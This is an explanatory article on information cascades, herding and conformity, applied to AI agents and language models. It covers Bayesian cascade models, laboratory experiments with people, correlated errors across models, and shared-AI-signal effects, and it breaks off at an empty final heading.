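# Herding, information cascades and conformity among AI agents

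## What are herding, information cascades and conformity?

Herding, information cascades and conformity are related ways in which members of a group make the same choice after seeing what others chose. Psychologists studied them in experiments from the 1950s, and economists published the first formal theory of cascades in 1992. Both were concerned with people, such as students judging the length of a line, diners picking a restaurant, or investors following other investors. The same questions now arise for AI agents, which are programs that make assessments or take actions on their own and often receive one another's answers as input. A group of these agents may do better than its members would separately, because each can use what the others found. It may also settle on an error that most of them would have avoided alone.

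### A loan application assessed in turn

Suppose a bank has ten AI agents assess the same loan application, one after another. Borrowers of this kind repay half the time. Each agent examines a different part of the applicant's file (one reads the bank statements, another checks the employment history) and finds evidence for or against approval. This evidence is the agent's private signal, which no other agent can see. Each signal is correct with probability q = 0.7, called the signal precision. Every agent records a verdict, approve or reject, and later agents can read the earlier verdicts but not the findings behind them.

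The first two agents each find favourable evidence and approve. Anyone who knows how the agents work can infer both signals from their verdicts and calculate that the borrower will repay with a probability of about 0.84. This is the public belief, the probability that an outsider would assign after seeing only the public actions.

Now the third agent finds something unfavourable. Taken alone, its signal would put the chance of repayment at 0.3. Combined with the two favourable signals, the estimate is 0.7, so the agent approves. It would also have approved on a favourable signal, so its verdict doesn't depend on what it found. This is an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of theory, defines an agent as being in a cascade if its best action is independent of its private signal.

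The fourth agent, if it understands the situation, learns nothing from the third approval. The public belief is still 0.84, so the fourth agent approves whatever it finds, and so do the other six. The ten approvals together then provide only as much evidence as the first two. If the applicant is going to default, five or six of the last eight agents will typically have found signs of it, but those signs don't affect any verdict.

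Herding, the broader term, means that agents choose alike because they respond to one another's choices, whether or not any of them has stopped using private evidence altogether. Bikhchandani and colleagues warn that usage varies. Some early theory used "herding" for what is now called a cascade, and some market studies use it only for following the majority against one's own signal. Conformity means changing one's answer towards a group's, for whatever reason. The third agent would have conformed if it had first written "reject" and then switched to "approve" on reading the earlier verdicts.

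A run of identical verdicts does not prove that a cascade took place. If the bank hid the earlier verdicts and each agent's signal were right 95 per cent of the time, all ten agents would approve a sound application in about 60 per cent of cases, each relying on its own evidence. A cascade can also lead an agent away from the crowd when each adoption makes the next one less profitable, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the first version of their survey. If the ten agents acted for ten lenders, each deciding whether to take a share of one loan, the remaining share might eventually be so small that the next agent would break the run by declining, whatever its own signal.

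### How one agent's verdict reaches another

Most AI agents today run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model answers a question piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. The text it receives, called its context, may include instructions, documents, the conversation so far and search results. The model can draw only on this context and what it learned in training. An agent combines a language model with ordinary software that assembles the context, passes it to the model, and carries out or forwards the output.

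An agent therefore "sees" another agent's choice when software copies that choice into its context. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) prints an example prompt in full. In the prompt, the model is in a meeting with 19 other people who must decide by majority vote which fruit to display in a room. It privately prefers the apple, but two people it asked beforehand both said banana. The model must then vote. The other people need not exist, because a few lines of text supply the whole social situation, and an experimenter can change any of those lines.

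Designers also decide how much information each agent passes on. A later agent may receive only a verdict, a verdict with reasons, a stated degree of confidence, or a tally of earlier verdicts. Cascade theory usually assumes that only actions are visible, since people often cannot or will not share the information behind their choices. Agents that exchange text can share their evidence too. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if all agents did so accurately, the shared evidence would keep growing and agents late in the sequence would almost surely choose correctly.

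Four arrangements account for most of the systems and experiments. In a chain, agents act in order, and each sees the output of all the agents before it or only the last one. The loan queue is a chain. In a panel, agents answer the same question and a program counts the votes. If the members cannot see one another's answers, the panel gives researchers a baseline of what the same agents choose independently. If they can watch the running tally, the panel becomes a chain. In a discussion, all the agents answer, read one another's answers and revise, often for several rounds. Influence can then travel in loops. One agent's argument may persuade a second, the second may repeat it to a third, and the first may then mistake the third's agreement for independent support. In a large population, agents may see only counts of earlier choices, not who made them or why, as a shopper sees how many people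 have downloaded an app.

### Evidence, pressure and common causes

Agents that agree may have influenced one another, and influence works in two ways. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch ran experiments in which a lone participant had to state a judgement aloud just after a group of equals had unanimously given a wrong one. His *Scientific American* article, *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), opens with the question of how strong the urge toward social conformity is. A participant who goes along with the group might think that so many people are unlikely to be mistaken, or he might know that they are mistaken and not want to stand out.

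In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* named the two possibilities. Informational influence is influence to accept what another person communicates "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to meet the positive expectations of others, which in practice means going along for the sake of agreement or approval. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other, since people sometimes say what they do not believe and sometimes accept an opponent's claim as evidence without wanting to please them.

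To separate normative from informational influence, Deutsch and Gerard kept the evidence the same and varied the social pressure. They ran a version of Asch's task with 101 students at New York University. Some students sat face to face with accomplices who gave wrong answers. Others sat behind partitions and saw only lights on a panel, which they believed showed fellow students' answers. Without any other manipulation, students made on average 7.08 errors in the direction of the false majority when face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions. The average behind the partitions rose to 12.47 when the experimenters told students that they formed a team and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets.

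That increase is hard to explain as learning from others. The lights were the same, the students had no new reason to think their companions accurate, and following a wrong majority lowered the team's chance of winning the prize. Seven of the fifteen students in the team condition said, without being asked, that they felt obliged to the others; nobody in the comparison condition did. We can't safely attribute all of the 5.92 errors that remained among anonymous strangers to informational influence, because many of those students hadn't understood that nobody could identify their answers.

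Deutsch and Gerard explained normative influence through feelings such as solidarity and alienation. We can test for it in a language model without attributing these feelings to it, by checking whether its answer changes when the evidence stays the same and only the social stakes change. Bito and colleagues do this in the fruit vote, where neither option is correct. They tell the model in one prompt that the ballot is secret and in another that every member will see each vote by name, and they count any difference in the votes as normative influence. To test informational influence, they instead tell the model that the other members have already seen the room and know its wall colour and lighting, which gives it a reason to listen to them.

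Agents can also agree without influencing each other. If all ten loan agents work from the same credit report and the report is wrong, all ten may approve the loan without seeing another verdict. The same can happen if they run on the same language model and reason alike. Economists call this spurious herding. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) notes that clustered trades may reflect a common reaction to a public announcement, and that earlier empirical work that only looked for clusters could not distinguish this from true herding. The same problem arises with the records of an AI system, where telling influence from common evidence requires a comparison, such as the independent baseline.

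Behaviour can also become uniform because each member benefits from matching the others, as with driving on the same side of the road, and sometimes because a manager imitates colleagues to protect a reputation. Several of these forces may act on a group at once, but it matters which one dominates because they have different remedies. If the loan agents were in a cascade, hiding their verdicts from one another would restore their independence, but it would not help if they all relied on one faulty credit report. A secret ballot should weaken normative influence without affecting informational influence.

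The causes also differ in how easily the uniformity they produce can be broken. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) argue in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that sanctions, a taste for conformity and the gains from matching others produce a rigid uniformity, which becomes more robust the longer it lasts. A cascade, however, stays fragile no matter how long it has run. In the loan case, suppose all the agents see one unfavourable document that is no more reliable than a single private signal. The public belief then falls from 0.84 to 0.7, and the next agent whose own evidence is unfavourable is exactly undecided. If undecided agents follow their own signals, verdicts start to carry information again.

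### Why following others is often right

The two papers that founded the theory appeared in 1992 and reached similar conclusions independently. Both start from agents who reason correctly and care only about making the right choice. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), people pay attention to what everyone else is doing because others' decisions may reflect information they lack. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a referee for an academic journal who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper he is reviewing. Because he cannot judge the paper's quality perfectly, he should give that rejection some weight, and a second earlier rejection should move him further.

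Following others can make an agent considerably more accurate. In the loan case, an agent that used only its own signal would be right 70 per cent of the time. A formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues give for the simplest cascade model implies that the cascade which eventually forms is right about 84 per cent of the time, so an agent late in the queue does well to join it. The gain depends on how accurate the signals are. If each signal is right 51 per cent of the time, the cascade is right only about 52 per cent of the time.

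The harm falls on those who come later. Banerjee illustrates it with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and a hundred people who arrive one by one. Everyone knows at the outset that A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better restaurant. Ninety-nine people have private signals in favour of B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes in. The second person infers that signal, which cancels out her own, so she goes by the initial odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem. All hundred end up in A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third person and everyone after would have chosen B.

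Everyone in this story does the best they can with what they know, but the second diner's choice harms the other 98 because it doesn't reveal her own information to them. Banerjee calls this a herd externality, and shows that a society may be better off if it makes some people rely only on their own information. The loss can be large. The loan queue settles on the wrong verdict about 16 per cent of the time, however many agents join it, whereas a majority vote among 101 agents with separate signals of the same quality would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

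Deference is not in itself a fault in people or programs. An agent that never changed its answer would never join a cascade, but it would also ignore whatever the others had discovered. Judging an agent requires separately measuring whether it gives others' choices the weight they deserve as evidence and whether the group ends up more accurate than its independent baseline. An agent can weigh others' choices correctly even when its group fails to beat that baseline. A count of changed answers is not very informative unless it separates harmful revisions (correct to wrong) from beneficial ones (wrong to correct).

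## How can rational agents end up ignoring their own evidence?

The loan queue is an example of the binary model, which Bikhchandani and colleagues set out in 1992. The model has two equally likely states of the world and two actions. Agents act in a fixed order, and each sees one private signal of precision q and all earlier actions. Signal errors are independent, an assumption that may fail when agents share a language model or a data source. An agent gains 1 if its action suits the state and 0 otherwise, with no reward for agreeing with others. All agents know these rules and reason correctly.

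### When a private signal stops mattering

Before considering its own signal, an agent uses the earlier verdicts to estimate the probability p that the borrower will repay, called the public belief. The odds of repayment are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a favourable signal multiplies these odds by q/(1 − q) and an unfavourable signal divides them by the same number. The agent approves the loan if the resulting odds are above 1.

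For an agent with an unfavourable signal, the resulting odds are above 1 only if p is greater than q. The agent then approves whatever its signal is, so it is in a cascade. Similarly, if p is below 1 − q, an agent rejects whatever its signal is. If p is between 1 − q and q, it follows its own signal. If p is exactly q or 1 − q, an agent whose signal goes against the public belief is indifferent, so the model needs a tie-breaking rule. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent follows its own signal.

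With q = 0.7, agents use their signals as long as the public belief lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A favourable and an unfavourable signal cancel out, so before a cascade the public belief depends only on the lead, the number of approvals minus the number of rejections. A lead of one puts the public belief at 0.7, still within the range. A lead of two gives odds of 49 to 9 and a public belief of 0.845, and a cascade starts.

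We can find how often the cascade is correct by taking the agents in pairs. Both signals in a pair are correct with probability q², or 0.49, and both are wrong with probability (1 − q)², or 0.09. In the remaining 42 per cent of cases the signals disagree and cancel out, so the next pair starts afresh. The cascade is therefore correct with probability q²/(q² + (1 − q)²), which is 0.49/0.58 or about 84.5 per cent, and wrong about 15.5 per cent of the time. On average, between three and four agents act on their own signals before a cascade starts, and the chance that ten agents decide without starting one is just over 1 per cent.

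The order in which the signals arrive can determine what the agents decide. If the first two agents find favourable evidence and the next two unfavourable, everyone approves, but if the same four findings arrive in the opposite order, everyone rejects.

In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a cascade is practically certain to start eventually if signals can take any finite number of values, not just two. If agents kept using their own signals, the record of their actions would eventually identify the true state almost with certainty. No single signal could then outweigh the record, so a cascade has to start by that point. It often starts much sooner, when the record is still unreliable.

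### How much the rule for ties matters

In the original 1992 model, an indifferent agent flips a coin, which makes cascades less accurate. When the second agent approves after the first, it may have found favourable evidence, or found unfavourable evidence and approved on the coin flip. The third agent can't tell which, but two approvals still outweigh its own signal. The Ohio State University lecture notes *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* give the probability of a wrong cascade as (2 − q)(1 − q)/(2(q² − q + 1)), which is about 25 per cent for q = 0.7.

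The table compares both versions with a majority vote among eleven agents who can't see one another's choices.

| Signal precision q | Correct cascade, ties by own signal | Correct cascade, ties by coin flip | Correct majority of eleven independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 69.2% | 63.2% | 75.3% |
| 0.7 | 84.5% | 75.3% | 92.2% |
| 0.8 | 94.1% | 85.7% | 98.8% |
| 0.9 | 98.8% | 94.0% | over 99.9% |

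Removing exact ties also lowers the accuracy of cascades. In *Observational Learning with a Budget*, Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025) let the precision of the signal differ between good and bad items. They find that cascades are correct 84 per cent of the time when both precisions are 0.7, but only about 75 per cent of the time when the signal is very slightly better at recognising bad items. In the second case, a favourable signal is slightly stronger than an unfavourable one, so a purchase by the first agent outweighs any unfavourable signal the second receives, and a cascade starts after a single action. Wu and colleagues show that, for this reason, spending an entire budget on better signals can make a correct cascade less likely.

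### The cost to later agents

Joining is rational for every agent in the queue. If the third agent rejected on unfavourable evidence, its chance of being right would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, and only later agents would benefit from seeing its signal. Banerjee described this externality with the two restaurants.

The bank could make better use of the same agents' evidence by hiding the first eleven verdicts until all eleven were in. Each of these agents would be right only 70 per cent of the time, which is worse than joining a cascade. However, their majority verdict would be right 92 per cent of the time, compared with at most 84.5 per cent in the ordinary queue, and every later agent could use it. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the general point that a group may do better if its first members' actions stay hidden for a while.

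Putting a slightly better-informed agent first can make the loss larger. Suppose the first agent's signal is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent. The first verdict outweighs each later agent's own signal, so they all copy it, and the queue is right 71 per cent of the time. If the first agent's signal is right only 69 per cent of the time, the second agent relies on its own evidence, and the cascade that eventually forms is right about 80 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their survey that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which stopped the junior judges from following the most experienced.

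When agents can choose when to act, they tend to act in the less helpful order, with the best-informed agent first, because it has the least to gain from waiting to see what others do. In a 1997 model by Zhang, which the survey describes, all the agents wait until the one with the most precise signal acts. The others then immediately copy it, so the whole group's choice depends on one signal.

### Why a long cascade is easy to break

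In the loan queue, where undecided agents follow their own signals, one contrary public document as reliable as a private signal is just enough to break a cascade of any length. If undecided agents flip a coin instead, a weaker document is enough, because the cascade may have started from one favourable signal and a coin flip. For q = 0.7, the document needs to be right only slightly more than 57 per cent of the time.

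New public information can break a cascade without reversing it, but it is more likely to correct a wrong cascade than to overturn a right one. Suppose the loan agents are wrongly approving when a public document correctly points to default. The public belief falls to 0.7. The next agent finds unfavourable evidence with probability 0.7 and rejects, which brings the belief back to 0.5. The later agents then have an 84.5 per cent chance of reaching the right answer, so the document corrects the error about 59 per cent of the time. If the agents were rightly approving and the document is misleading, they end up in a wrong cascade only about 5 per cent of the time.

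Repeated public disclosures help considerably even when they are rare. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the probability that a queue is in a correct cascade at its thousandth agent, when private signals are right 75 per cent of the time and agents break ties by coin flip. Without public information, the probability was 0.81. Adding an average of one public signal per thousand agents, no more reliable than a private one, raised it to 0.86, and adding ten raised it to 0.98. If disclosures continue indefinitely, agents eventually settle on the right action.

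Public information released after a cascade has begun benefits everyone, because agents' actions have already stopped revealing their own evidence and can't become less informative. But a weak public signal released before the first decision can leave some agents worse off, because the first agent's action may then reveal less about its own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that early, sketchy reports about the benefits of oat bran may have done more harm than good by setting off a fad.

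A cascade can also break because agents suspect that circumstances have changed. The Ohio State notes give an example with very precise signals (q = 0.9) and a 5 per cent chance that the right action changes after a hundred decisions. If agents could see all the earlier signals, the group would switch actions about 5 per cent of the time. When they see only earlier actions, it switches more than 9 per cent of the time. Some groups therefore abandon a choice that is still right, because a slight doubt is enough to make agents consult their own evidence.

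Clear examples are harder to find outside the model. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. None planted a new hybrid corn in 1945, 60 per cent did in 1947, and only 3 per cent did two years later. By then the growers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse, so they may have dropped it because of their own experience, even though the pattern looks like a fragile cascade.

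### What changes the result

Cascades depend on actions revealing too little about agents' signals. Suppose the loan agents report a probability of repayment instead of a verdict, and an agent gains more the closer its report is to the outcome. Each agent then does best by reporting its actual belief. Different signals lead to different reports, so later agents can work out every signal and the group eventually learns the truth. This works only if the range of possible reports is wide enough. If the form caps reports at 75 per cent, an agent has to report 75 whenever its belief is higher. After three favourable signals, the fourth agent would report 75 whatever it found, and a cascade would start.

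Giving agents more options doesn't always help. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that an attractive middle option can make things worse if agents settle on it too soon. How choices are rewarded also matters. In Banerjee's 1992 model, agents can choose any number between 0 and 1, but only the correct one earns a reward. Because a near miss earns nothing, an agent has no reason to shift its choice slightly in response to its own evidence. The group can therefore settle on a wrong number despite having infinitely many to choose from.

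The strength of the signals also matters. In the binary model, a private signal can never take an agent from even odds to more than 70 per cent confidence. But the loan agents might usually find weak clues and occasionally find something close to proof, such as a forged bank statement. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) analysed signals of any strength. They showed that when all agents want the same thing, as in the loan queue, and see all past actions, the group is certain to learn the truth eventually if and only if signals are unbounded. Signals are unbounded if, for any level of confidence short of certainty, in either direction, an agent has some chance of receiving a signal that would take it there from even odds. With such signals, an agent with strong enough evidence will eventually break a wrong run, however long it has lasted.

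This work also separated cascades from herds. Smith and Sørensen wrote in the abstract of their 1996 working paper that cascades "might never arise, even though herds must". With unbounded signals, strong enough evidence could still have changed any agent's action, so no agent is in a cascade. Yet from some point on, all agents choose the same, correct action. If agents want different things, past actions may instead stop giving anyone useful guidance, leaving each type of agent split between two actions forever.

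Even with unbounded signals, learning can be extremely slow, and for some signal distributions the expected time until the last wrong action is infinite. According to the survey, no data could distinguish a world in which decisive signals are extremely rare from one in which they never occur, and for a group of realistic size the two may look the same.

Limiting what agents see can also help. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011) studied agents who see only some of their predecessors, selected partly at random. When signals are unbounded, the condition for learning is mild. The working-paper version shows that the group learns the truth as long as no fixed, finite set of agents remains the only source of observations for infinitely many others. A group can fail this condition if, for example, everyone sees only the first ten agents. When signals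 are bounded, most networks still fail to learn, including those in which every agent sees all its predecessors. Some random networks succeed because certain agents see so little that they must rely on their own signals, which gives the others new information.

All these results assume that agents know how good one another's evidence is. *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity* (Chen, 2026, *American Economic Review*) drops this assumption. Its agents consider a range of possibilities for the quality of other agents' signals and choose the action with the best worst-case result. With enough of this uncertainty, cascades are almost certain whatever the signals are really like. Even a minimal amount can cause cascades when signals are bounded, and herds on the wrong action when they are unbounded.

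An earlier conference poster by Chen explains why a run of identical choices becomes harder to leave as it grows, unlike a cascade in the binary model. If an agent joins the run, the worst case is that the others knew nothing, so the agent has gone against only its own signal. If it breaks the run, the worst case is that all the others were very well informed. This second risk grows with every agent who joins, while the first stays the same.

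Both overestimating and underestimating others' evidence can do harm. In a supplement to the article, Chen shows that, for a class of unbounded signals, agents can herd on the wrong action if they think others' signals might be more informative than they are. If all the possibilities they consider understate the others' signals by enough, their actions never settle. Chen also shows that when agents have more than two options and are sufficiently uncertain, they end up choosing the safest one. In the loan queue, this might mean that every agent refers the application to someone else, whatever it found.

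### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with people. They secretly chose one of two urns at random. Two thirds of the balls in one urn carried one mark, and two thirds in the other carried another, so a single draw had a precision of about 0.67. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which urn they thought it came from, earning money for correct guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 periods in which earlier announcements were lopsided enough to justify one. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also observed substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming.

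These experiments show that cascades occur among people, but they are weaker evidence of how carefully people weigh information, because someone who just counts the earlier announcements, adds their own draw and goes with the majority will usually make the same choice as someone who applies Bayes' rule.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, examined this with data from 13 experiments, covering 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. Because many people had faced similar situations, he could estimate how often their own signal was wrong in each one. A person who wants to be right should go against their signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds of it being wrong exceeded 2 to 1. In situations where participants would have earned more by following others, most decisions were mistaken. According to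 an earlier version of the paper, participants earned on average 53 per cent of the possible payoff in these situations, little more than they would have earned by guessing.

If the loan agents behaved like this, the third agent would still join the cascade, because after two approvals the odds are 7 to 3 that its unfavourable signal is wrong. With a signal precision of 0.65, the odds would be just under 2 to 1, and it would reject the loan. Rejecting would make it less likely to be right but would also reveal its evidence to every agent after it. People lose money by relying too much on their own signals, but doing so can therefore help the group.

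A 2013 reanalysis by Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, which used more data and a modified method, also found that people give too much weight to their own signals, but less than Weizsäcker had estimated (reviewed in Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Through Imitation*). A 2022 study by De Filippis and colleagues found this bias only when people's own signals conflicted with what others had done.

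People can also make the opposite mistake of relying on others too much. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four participants chose at a time. All four had seen the same earlier choices, so their agreement partly repeated old information. To avoid counting the same evidence several times, later participants sometimes needed to go against some of the choices they saw. They rarely did, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring their predecessors.

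In an experiment by Agranov and colleagues, participants benefited from seeing others' choices, even though these gave them no new evidence. Groups of eight guessed the majority colour in an urn over 20 rounds, and each participant received a new signal with a precision of 0.6 in every round. Some participants saw everyone's signals, while others also saw everyone's past guesses. A perfect reasoner would do equally well in both conditions, but people did better when they could see the guesses. They relied on the guesses mainly when the signals were nearly balanced and hard to count, so they probably benefited from others' work in adding up the evidence.

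When participants saw only their own signals and the others' guesses, they still did better than people working alone. Increasing the group from four to eight didn't improve their results, although larger groups did better when everyone could see all the signals.

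## What changes when the agents share a model or an information source?

Loan agents that run on the same language model, or read the same credit report, tend to misjudge the same applicants, so their errors are not independent, as the basic cascade model assumes they are. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent agents, and a later agent that reads their verdicts has to work out how much of that agreement comes from the shared model or report.

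### How many independent judgements is a group worth?

Suppose the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together. The variance of the average of n such judgements is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the judgements were independent. The group is therefore worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judgements. This is its effective number. With r = 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent agents and a hundred are worth 1.98. Adding agents can never raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 2 here.

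Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Simulated independent voters with the same individual error rates reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

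The effective number describes how much an average varies, but it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. If eleven loan agents have a signal precision of 0.7 and their signals are independent, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time. If they all read the same document for half of the applications and each reads a different one for the other half, the correlation is 0.5 and the majority is right 81 per cent of the time. If instead, for every application, each agent has a 71 per cent chance of reading one common document and otherwise reads its own, the correlation is still 0.5, but the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time because the common document almost always decides the vote.

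### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Models from different companies still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40).

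Weaker models can be more independent without being more useful. In the same study, ten judges built from five small models with publicly available weights were equivalent to between three and four independent judges, but their majority was right only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the three leading models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of more than 350 models, also found that accurate models make similar errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers.

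Part of this overlap arises because some questions have a tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this and for each model's error rate across 38 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the remaining agreement on wrong answers averaged about 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for the least alike. The correction helps identify unusually similar models, but a wrong answer that misleads every model still wins the vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

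Correlated forecasting errors call for similar caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give an event a 50 per cent chance will have identical errors whatever happens, even if no better forecast was possible.

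A panel can still be useful when its effective number of independent votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations that were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel outperformed each of its members.

### A queue in which some agents consult the same AI

These measurements concern agents that cannot see one another. In *AI in Information Cascades*, Wang (2026) studies agents that can, using the binary cascade model with an added common signal. Before anyone acts, an AI produces one signal, which is right with probability qA. Each arriving agent is an AI user with probability λ, and an AI user sees this signal and has no other private evidence. Otherwise, the agent is independent and receives a fresh signal that is right with probability qI. All agents see the earlier actions but not which type of agent took each one.

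In the loan queue, the AI users might all consult the same credit-scoring service. Later agents have to estimate both whether the borrower will repay and what the service predicted. Wang explains in *ai information cascades*, a written summary of the model, that a run of approvals is evidence that the borrower will repay, but also that many agents were reacting to one favourable AI signal.

Sharing a model or an information source has two opposing effects. Agents that repeat the common signal produce longer runs of identical actions, which encourages herding. Rational observers know this and give such runs less weight, which makes them more willing to use their own evidence. Wang calls these the echo-herding and echo-discount effects.

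Suppose half of the loan agents use the same AI, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and the others have independent signals that are right 70 per cent of the time. The first agent approves. If the second agent uses the AI, it approves too, whatever its signal, because an unfavourable signal would mean that the first agent did not use the AI and had better evidence. The second approval might therefore reveal nothing, so a careful observer discounts it. The public belief after two approvals is only 0.71, compared with 0.845 in the ordinary queue. But 0.71 is still above 0.7, the accuracy of the independent signals, so a cascade starts. It will be wrong 29 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as a cascade in the ordinary queue.

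Wang finds three regimes, depending on how precise the AI is.

When the AI is less precise than independent signals, AI users start following earlier actions before independent agents do, so the AI signal never becomes public. If more than half of the agents use the AI, wrong cascades are more common than in the ordinary queue. The effect of a smaller share depends on what undecided agents do. If they follow their own signals, any share of AI users makes wrong cascades more common. If they flip a coin, a small share makes wrong cascades less common. Because the first agent might be an AI user, its action is slightly weaker evidence than an independent signal, so a second agent with a contrary signal is no longer undecided and follows its own signal.

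When the AI is much more precise than an independent signal, the first action is slightly stronger evidence than one independent signal, because it may have come from an AI user. Later independent agents therefore all copy it until an AI user breaks the run. An AI user whose signal points the other way does not copy it, however long the run has become, and this reveals the AI signal to everyone. For everyone to follow the AI from then on, its signal must outweigh two independent ones, the first agent's and that of the next agent to act. This happens if qA is greater than qI²/(qI² + (1 − qI)²), which is about 0.845 when qI = 0.7. Above this threshold, everyone ends up following the AI, and the probability of a wrong cascade is 1 − qA. The share of AI users affects only how soon this happens. Even if only one agent in a hundred uses the AI, the group eventually does exactly as well as the AI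 alone, so the independent agents' signals do not improve its accuracy.

**The AI is moderately more precise.** If qA is between 0.7 and 0.845, an AI user can still reveal the signal, but independent agents then go back to using their own evidence and may overturn it. A better AI can make this correction less likely. When one agent in ten uses the AI, the probability of a wrong cascade jumps from about 11.7 per cent just below the threshold to 15.5 per cent just above it. The group does not do as well again until the AI is right about 88 per cent of the time. Wang also finds a smaller jump of 2.9 percentage points at a lower level of precision.

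The sharp jumps depend on the model's simplifying assumptions that AI users have no evidence of their own, that they all see the same signal, and that everyone knows how common and how accurate the AI is. If agents were unsure how common or accurate the AI was, they would not all change their behaviour at the same level of precision.

### When everyone sees the AI's prediction

Sometimes everyone sees the same AI output, such as a warning label on a news story. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models people who judge in turn whether a story is true. Each person has a private impression that is right with probability q, and sees the earlier judgements and a shared AI prediction that is right with probability α.

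If the AI's accuracy, α, is at least q, the accuracy of each person's own impression, the first person follows the AI whatever their own impression. The second person learns nothing from that choice and also follows the AI, as does everyone after. Lu and colleagues call this condition the Gateway. When it holds, no human evidence enters the public record. With q = 0.7, this happens once the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, whereas in Wang's model the AI has to be right more than 84.5 per cent of the time before it alone determines the outcome.

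Below the Gateway, people use their own impressions at first, and the AI only gives one side a head start. With q = 0.7, the group ends up agreeing with a correct prediction 89 per cent of the time and overturns a wrong one 62 per cent of the time. These figures do not depend on α. A group that always follows the AI is exactly as accurate as the AI.

A group can therefore do better when its members trust an AI less than its accuracy warrants. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, a group that knows this will follow it and be right equally often. If people instead treat the AI as slightly less reliable than their own impressions, the group will be right about 82 per cent of the time. Following the AI becomes the better policy only when it is right more than 84.5 per cent of the time, which is also Wang's threshold. Trusting a weak AI too much does more damage. In one simulation, the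 group's accuracy fell from about 77 to 55 per cent when people overrated an AI that was right only 55 per cent of the time.

Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an earlier experiment, in which 480 sequences of eleven people judged news stories. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time and people's own impressions only about 51.5 per cent, so perfect reasoners would have given the AI about 18 times as much weight as an impression. People who saw the AI's prediction after forming an impression gave it, on average, about half as much weight as that impression, and as much as three or four earlier judgements. The average person was therefore below the Gateway, although the accuracy figures would put the participants far above it. About a fifth of participants fell into a group that gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. The average result agrees with Weizsäcker's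 finding that people rely too much on their own signals, but it comes from a single experiment in which those signals were barely better than guessing.

### Counting one source many times

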